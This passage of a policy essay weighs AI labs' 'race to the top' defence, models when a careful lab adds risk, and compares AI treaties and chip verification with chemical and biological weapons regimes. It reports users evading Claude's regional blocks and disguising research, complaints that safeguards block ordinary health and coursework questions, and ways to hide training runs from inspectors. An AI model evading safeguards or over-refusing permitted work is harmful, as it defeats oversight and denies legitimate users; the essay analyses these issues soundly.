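Some also suspect AI companies of offering voluntary rules to keep binding ones away. Amodei wrote in his September essay that laws take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Two months later he published an outline for legislation, which weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's lobbying on bills that would cost it money will be better evidence of its motives than either essay.

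### What the companies answer

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest reply, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if careful people decline to build AI, they either deprive humanity of its benefits or hand AI to authoritarian governments. Anthropic instead aims to show that a careful company can also succeed, so that others copy it. He calls this a "race to the top".

In his November sequel, Amodei explains how the copying works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to become more interested in it. He claims that a company run this way can make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist, which contradicts the critics' second step. But he also admits that a leading company does more to raise the others' standards, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

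Amodei's second argument for building frontier models is that safety researchers need them. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are different, and that spending an extra year or two studying them before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

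Virologists used much the same argument to defend the ferret experiments. The AI companies' version shows that someone needs access to powerful models, but not that the same company must sell them or hurry to build the next one. Amodei's own plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees suggests that people can study a model without owning it. Someone still has to pay to train the model, however, and at present that is mostly companies with products to sell.

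Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The prospect of such cures is a strong argument against giving up AI for good, but a weaker one against delaying it, because a delay would only postpone them. Some patients would die in the meantime, and Amodei himself accepts part of that harm when he asks the industry to slow down.

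Amodei warns of catastrophe, but he does not usually compare AI with germs. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that future models would be useful machines "similar to cars or airplanes", lethal if badly designed or misused. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called cars, airplanes or drugs the best analogy "at least at the current stage", and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Cremieux quotes this passage and another from the same essay, in which Amodei says that AI will reshape world politics as nuclear weapons did, perhaps more so.

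Critics object to the comparison with cars for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares call it disingenuous coming from someone who puts the chance of catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. The anonymous biologist thinks it makes AI sound too dangerous, arguing that companies generally build what customers want and that nobody has shown that current models make mass murder easier than other technologies do.

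An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until a regulator certifies it, so the comparison with aviation implies that AI companies shouldn't approve their own models. Certification can fail too, as it did with the 737 MAX, where the FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing's own staff. But the comparison is misleading about learning from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, and the industry carries on. If an AI catastrophe were as large as Amodei fears, nobody could count on learning from the first one. An escaped pandemic virus is a better comparison for that risk, because a single failure can reach almost everyone.

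### Why Joe Carlsmith joined anyway

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, studying the risks of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is an unusual defence of the company because it accepts so much of the case against it.

He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the disaster. He says no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and the best plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem. He doesn't believe that medical and economic benefits justify the risk at present. The only defence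 he considers viable is that someone else might build the technology anyway. He writes that governments in a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or its competitors to do what they are doing.

But that isn't the world he lives in, and he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study frontier models and publish the results, share credible evidence of danger, and support regulation from inside the industry. He feels worse about the present AI scene when he imagines it without Anthropic. He says he is less sure than he would like, partly because the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a company that does harm overall, so his decision doesn't depend entirely on that judgment.

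Carlsmith grants several objections to his joining Anthropic. The company already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. He needs its approval to publish about his work there, and his colleagues and pay could bias his judgement. His presence may also lead outsiders to trust the company more than they should. One reader asked why someone helping to shape and assess Claude would accept shares that might lose value if he found a serious problem. An Anthropic employee replied that his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

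### When a careful company makes things worse

Carlsmith compares a world with Anthropic to one without it. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, but an example with invented numbers shows what would have to be true for the world with Anthropic to be safer.

Suppose governments will have effective controls on AI in ten years' time. Until then, the existing companies will build ten dangerous systems, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the chances together gives a total risk of 20 percent. (The exact chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, but the simple sum is close enough.)

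A careful company now joins the race. Each of its systems has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and it builds half of all the systems, so the average risk per system falls to 1.5 percent. If the industry still builds ten systems, the total risk falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. But the new competitor makes everyone hurry. If the industry builds 12 systems in the same ten years, the total is 18 percent and the careful company has still helped. If it builds 15, the total is 22.5 percent and the company has made things worse. The two effects cancel out at about 13.3 systems, when the race is one-third faster.

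More generally, if a careful company reduces the average risk per system by a fraction r, it does more harm than good once it speeds up the race by more than

r / (1 − r)

In the example r is 0.25, so the limit is 0.25 / 0.75, or one-third. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| What the careful company does | Average risk per system | Speed-up that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
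| Builds a quarter of all systems | 1.75% | 14% |
| Builds half of all systems | 1.5% | 33% |
| Builds half, and rivals copy enough of its precautions to cut their own risk to 1.5% | 1.25% | 60% |
| Builds half, but the rush raises the risk of every system by a fifth | 1.8% | 11% |

A company isn't justified merely by being safer than its rivals. If the rivals build their ten systems regardless and the careful company adds five, the total risk rises from 20 to 25 percent. To lower the risk, the company has to displace riskier systems or make its rivals safer. This is why so much of Amodei's defence depends on the race to the top. His story about recruits describes a plausible way for precautions to spread, but we can't tell from it how much safer the rivals became.

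The example also assumes that outside controls arrive on a fixed date. If the careful company's warnings brought them two years sooner, the industry would have time to build only four-fifths as many systems. If its lobbying or its reassuring presence delayed them, the industry would have time to build more. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for Anthropic. The argument that others would build it anyway shows only that the risk would not be zero without the company, not whether the company raises or lowers it.

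Every company in the race can use the same excuse, and together they may produce a result that none of them wants. Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should therefore act as it hopes all its competitors will. He answers that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not influence them. Although this casts doubt on whether one company's withdrawal would end the race, it doesn't justify opposing a law that stops everyone at once, and Carlsmith wants Anthropic to support efforts of that kind.

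Some critics argue that an AI company can't justify building a dangerous technology by calculating that its own version would be less dangerous than others. They say that if several people are planning to kill a man, nobody may join them on the grounds that his own method is less likely to work. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. But a surgeon normally asks the patient first, and no AI company has the consent of the people it puts at risk. An elected government could provide a rough substitute by licensing the work.

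### Five suspicious cases in biology

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published evidence about the danger from its own products. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes abuses of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Five of the cases concerned biology. Several news reports called them possible attempts to build biological weapons, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

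Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article, summarises all five:

- a grant application to look for mutations that help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, to spread or to evade immunity;
- plans to look for mutations that could adapt a dangerous bird flu to mammals;
- a search for mutations that would make an orthopoxvirus, a relative of smallpox, less harmful to mice;
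- an atlas of toxins for a drug development programme;
- the redesign of toxins by computer, including some that are serious threats to public health.

The term "gain-of-function" caused much of the argument that followed. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson quotes a passage on chikungunya from Anthropic's report that uses the term in its broad sense, which covers much harmless biology as well as the disputed experiments. Amodei linked to the report when he listed "bioterrorism" among AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend. But the report's conclusion was more cautious. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes its statement that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. Anthropic thought the cases showed that "state actors of concern" were doing significant dual-use research and routinely getting round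 its controls.

Some virologists thought Anthropic had made ordinary science sound sinister. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told the journal Science that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic research. According to Dnews, he argued that scientists often put naturally occurring mutations into a suitable virus, or a harmless stand-in for one, to see what the mutations do. The orthopoxvirus case supports him, since its stated aim was a weaker virus. The chikungunya project is harder to call routine, because the researchers planned to pass the virus repeatedly through live animals and keep the most harmful variants each time. The July 2026 policy would probably have barred federal money for such work in the United States.

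Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, took a position in between. Wain-Hobson quotes him as saying that he had seen nothing in the cases that researchers couldn't have done without AI, but that AI puts the methods within reach of more people. Anthropic similarly judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with analysing data and designing the study in the bird flu case. If that is typical of the five cases, they are weak evidence that Anthropic has created a new biological danger. But they did not involve its most capable models, so they can't show how much those models would help.

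The users' behaviour worried people more than the science did. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got round regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. The chikungunya project was to take place at a military research institute. Wain-Hobson complains that none of the experts he read mentioned the concealment, which he thinks conscientious researchers wouldn't need. But Anthropic doesn't serve some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work. Disguising the purpose of an experiment is more suspicious, although a scientist might do it because the safeguards block too much.

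Anthropic could not tell whether the users' work was legitimate and erred on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, agreed that the evidence could not show a link to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publications, institutions and funding. Governments have had the same difficulty with suspicious laboratories for decades, and an AI company has even less information because it sees only the conversation and the account details.

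Other readers thought the warning was serious whatever the five users intended. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) wrote that she was "very, very worried", partly because Anthropic had blocked the work voluntarily and no law required it to. Thomas Inglesby, who in 2014 helped estimate the odds of a laboratory-made pandemic, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

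A professor quoted in Science had nearly the opposite worry, that companies like Anthropic could decide which research was too dangerous "and then they can just shut it down". Wain-Hobson had little patience with this, and asked whether the professor would rather leave the decision to academics, who had backed the ferret experiments. But the complaint has some force. Anthropic's newest models refuse many biological questions, and *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the company moved some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. The anonymous biologist had already complained in June that Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. A scientist whom an AI company mistakes for a weapons maker may never learn why it turned him away, whereas one whose grant application fails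 can usually read the reviewers' comments and apply again.

Gounder and the professor disagree about how much to block, but neither wants to leave the choice to a company. A public body could set the rules for suspicious biology and hear appeals. It would also have a better chance than a company of enforcing a refusal. Wain-Hobson says the operator in the chikungunya case was using Claude again within days of the ban. A user whom Anthropic does keep out can try a competitor. Google told the BBC that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents.

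## Weapons treaties as a model for AI agreements

A law could make every American AI company turn away the same suspicious users, but those users could still go to a Chinese model. Since 2023, researchers have drafted international agreements to deal with this problem. They often borrow provisions from the CWC and treat the BWC as a warning. By December 2026, no government had adopted any of these drafts.

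### What the drafters borrow

Wasil and colleagues studied the CWC, the BWC, the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls. They asked what each agreement was for, what powers it created, who governed it, and what happened when a member broke it.

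Much of their advice concerns how to run an AI body. It could reserve seats for the leading AI powers, as the OPCW's council does for countries with advanced chemical industries. It should be wary of deciding everything by consensus, which has let Russia hold up changes to the Wassenaar lists. It could also offer members benefits for joining, such as access to safe AI applications, much as the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry.

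The study by Wasil and colleagues is better at suggesting provisions an AI agreement could include than at showing which ones worked in past treaties. It says the power to make challenge inspections has played a crucial role in the effectiveness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no member has ever requested one. The study also covers only agreements that governments had signed, so its cases can't show what makes governments sign.

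An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, just as defectors exposed Biopreparat. But the IAEA could then send inspectors, whose findings led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal, while BWC members had no inspectors to send after the defectors came forward. Inspectors may therefore be most useful for following up tips, in which case an AI treaty would need to protect whistleblowers as well as provide for routine visits.

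Drafters of an AI treaty also have to decide whether every country gets the same rules. The BWC and CWC impose the same ban on all members, while the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep their weapons. Several of the AI proposals that Hatz reviewed follow the nuclear pattern. Under one of them, "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits, and deny chips to countries that stayed outside. This arrangement could divide the world into haves and have-nots, as many countries complain the NPT does. Copying the CWC would be fairer, but the United States and China would have to accept the same limits as everybody else.

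*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the CWC, the NPT and Wassenaar as models for a "pause button" that would let governments halt the training of any AI model that uses more than a set amount of compute. The paper chooses compute as the trigger because nobody can test a model for dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas people can count the training operations before the model exists.

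A worldwide registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner, much as the CWC tracks certain chemicals through declarations. Some other tools have no chemical counterpart. With "offline licensing", a chip would stop after a certain amount of work unless a regulator issued a new code. Another tool would restrict which chips can exchange data at high speed, so that nobody could join thousands of them into one machine. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of this hardware isn't ready.

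The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4, and would monitor runs between 10²² operations and that limit. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023. Like the CWC, the draft provides for declarations, a technical body to check them, and challenge inspections.

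MIRI's draft would also ban research into training powerful models with less compute. That goes further than the BWC, whose negotiators removed the word "research" from their text. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.

### What an inspector could check

Chips are the closest thing in AI to tonnes of a chemical ingredient, because an inspector could count them and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

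Chemicals are easier to inspect than chips in one respect, because factories use them up. Once a company has turned thiodiglycol into ink, it can't make mustard gas from it. A chip used to answer customers' questions in the morning can help train a forbidden model in the afternoon, so inspectors have to monitor it for years. Chips are also hard to detect because they are small and, unlike uranium, give off no radiation. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

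A satellite can find a large data centre far more easily than a germ laboratory, and the centre's power use is also hard to hide. A site with 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that a deal with China to slow AI would be unverifiable and would slow only the United States, partly because AI work gives off no gas for a satellite to detect. The argument is wrong about the building, which satellites can see, but right about the work inside, because a satellite can't tell whether the chips are training a model or running one.

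Evidence from outside a building can mislead. In his article for CEPA, James Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan because of satellite images and a sample of nearby soil. Lewis calls the suspected weapons biological, but the sample had seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. A government that suspected a data centre of breaking an AI agreement would want to send inspectors inside.

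In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check the records that training runs leave. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in its memory, in a form its owner couldn't alter. The company would keep a log of the data and settings it had used. An inspector could then pick a few chips, rerun short stretches of training from the log, and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If they didn't, the company had used the chips for something it had not declared.

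The inspector would have to account for nearly all of a site's work. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, so a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take up only about 8 percent of the total. Training has also become harder to recognise. Much of it now consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from its successes, and during the attempts the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn the company's methods, the same risk that made drug companies so wary of visits.

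**Model weights** are like a vial of pathogen. Even a very large model fits on a pocket-sized drive, which needs no freezer. An inspector could compare the fingerprints of two files to confirm that a company is selling the same model that evaluators tested, but no inspection could prove that nobody had kept another copy. Running a stolen copy would take far fewer chips than training the model did.

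Both conventions judge activities by their purpose, which is what an inspector could learn least about. Under a general purpose criterion for AI, nearly every frontier model would be legal, since its owner could point to millions of peaceful customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues and the MIRI drafters avoid this problem by restricting training runs by size. A size limit is much easier to apply, but it goes out of date, as a list of forbidden germs does.

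### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run is

N = C / (R × u × T)

where C is the number of operations in the run, R is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40 percent of that for 90 days, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, then needs about 32,000 chips. A more patient developer who let the run last a year would need about 8,000.

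Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed much further. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, about 1,200 chips will be enough after three years. They would fill 150 ordinary servers and draw less than two megawatts. Many buildings use that much power, so the site would be easy to miss.

The threefold rate is a round number. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to the 32,000 chips and adds a much faster, invented rate to show what might happen if AI systems took over most of the research.

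| Time for the compute needed to halve | Reduction per year | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5,400 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1,400 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 220 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 32 |

The central estimate hardly changes the answer, but the range matters a lot. Inspectors might find 5,400 chips but would have little hope of finding 220. The data also end before AI companies began training models heavily to reason through problems, so the current rate may be higher. But companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a smuggler with 1,400 chips might not know how to use them as well as OpenAI could.

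The same formula shows a gap between two limits that often appear in proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁰ operations a second as an example of a threshold for a group of chips, and 10²⁵ operations as an example for a training run. The first threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100s. A developer with a third as many would fall below it but could still finish a run ten times larger than the second threshold in three months. MIRI's limit of 16 chips closes this gap, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ operations that its draft forbids. But the limit would also apply to universities and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

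Al Ramiah and colleagues know that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. They suggest that experts meet regularly and lower it when tests of ability justify this, for example when a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute. The European Commission can already revise the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. Treaties take longer to change. CWC members took 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add Novichoks to the treaty's schedules. At a threefold annual rate, the compute needed would fall about sixfold in that time, and 243-fold in the five years between BWC review conferences.

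### Whether chips make AI easier to verify than germs

The supply of chips offers one reason for optimism. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that hardware gives governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms don't, because it is tangible and few companies make it. She also cites Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear inspections and thinks verifying an AI treaty could be made no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. That would require governments to focus on chips and develop the verification methods in advance.

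Biology has no comparable bottleneck. Anthrax grows in soil, and culturing it doesn't require a machine that only one company makes. Training a new frontier model in 2026 required a very large data center full of expensive parts from a handful of suppliers. The optimists are right that this kind of training is easier to check than work on biological weapons, and perhaps easier than work on chemical weapons.

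But the advantage shrinks as methods improve, and it never applied to copying a finished model. A treaty signed now might start with checks as good as the CWC's, but within several years they could be little better than the BWC's unless members kept lowering the limits. This is why MIRI proposes a ban on efficiency research, although such a ban is unattractive.

The number of suppliers may also grow. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, though it licenses some sales, and China is building up its own chip industry in response. To take part in a registry, China would also have to tell its main rival how many chips it had obtained despite those restrictions.

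Lewis doubts that anyone can write lasting limits on AI yet. The countries that control missile exports set limits by range and payload, which engineers can measure and whose meaning changes little over decades. He thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set comparable limits for it. He also recalls that China, in talks on conventional weapons, deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators could do the same with compute, since a cap on the size of training runs would restrict the country with the most chips more than one that had learned to do without them.

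Lewis would rather address AI through existing weapons treaties, for example with a political pledge by the United States, China and Russia not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The pledge would fit easily within the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans designing such weapons with any tool, but it would not address an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

Differences in ownership also make the weapons treaties harder to apply to AI. Governments owned the arsenals that the two conventions banned, and chemical companies gave up hardly any products. The most capable AI models belong to private companies, and an AI agreement would require them to give up their next model. An army and a hospital may also use the same model, so an inspector would see both military and medical secrets.

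### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop trying to restrict powerful AI to a small number of people and organizations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs keep making it possible for more people to build them. They say a non-proliferation policy would therefore need extraordinary international coordination and would fail the first time somebody released a forbidden model.

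They also think the attempt would do harm, because licences and limits on compute would leave a few companies in control of AI. If people all depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt to it. They would put most defences where attacks arrive. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but an email provider can check the links and block the message. For biological attacks, similar defences include screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and preparing vaccines.

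This is a good argument about ordinary crime, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws in their own software, and a bank can survive some fraud while it learns. It is weaker for a new pandemic. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but the public waited eleven months for the first authorised doses in Britain and America.

The deeper disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because institutions change slowly, and they don't expect it to escape human control suddenly. If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and adapt. The MIRI drafters expect a single failure to leave nobody alive to adapt. Evidence about how fast AI systems are improving therefore matters more for choosing between these views than any example from arms control.

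Countries can combine parts of both approaches. They already have hospitals as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, and DNA screening would help whether or not governments track AI chips. But a government can't follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to keep AI widely available while also enforcing a limit of 16 chips.

### Promises and checks in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI). It was the closest thing the United States had to a national agreement on AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. They also agreed to set up an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator,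 and have an independent board committee oversee everything. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is legally weaker than the BWC, which binds its members, but it provides for more checking. The quality of that checking is up to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and names no single testing method. By contrast, CWC inspectors work for an organisation that the inspected country doesn't control and follow procedures that every member has accepted.

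The companies later accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The independent board committees "will aim to" meet by then too. Congress could make such duties compulsory. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the accord's principles. The law firm also reports that plaintiffs have sued the companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow AI development. Competition law might forbid such coordination, but a statute could protect the companies from these suits when they agree on a common limit.

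Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to a CWC inspection. In October the company gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to the redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms resemble the CWC's managed access.

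Unlike a country under the CWC, Anthropic chose its inspector, and it can also decide how much access to give each evaluator. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has narrower access than METR and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. A treaty based on chips would have to verify this information, and METR is an American non-profit rather than an agency with Chinese inspectors.

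OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to sign. Early access matters because a model can become dangerous long before it is for sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

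Governments only held talks with each other. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were also meant to share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

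An unwritten understanding is weaker than even a BWC-style promise, because nobody can say exactly what would break it. The incident channel resembles the BWC's duty to consult and could be useful in a crisis, but each side would decide what to tell the other. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an AI equivalent of the OPCW while he is president.

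In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about an earlier stage of treaty-making. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, which the letter says do not exist. It does not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate slowing could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

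BWC members took a similar step when they set up VEREX in 1991, and their protocol failed anyway. Research into chip registries and training logs might not lead to an agreement either, but without it, a government that wanted an AI treaty would be proposing a ban it did not know how to check, as Britain did in 1968.

Some supporters of the letter would not wait for other countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could slow its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad, just as Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons came before the BWC. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which could change as its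 companies improve.
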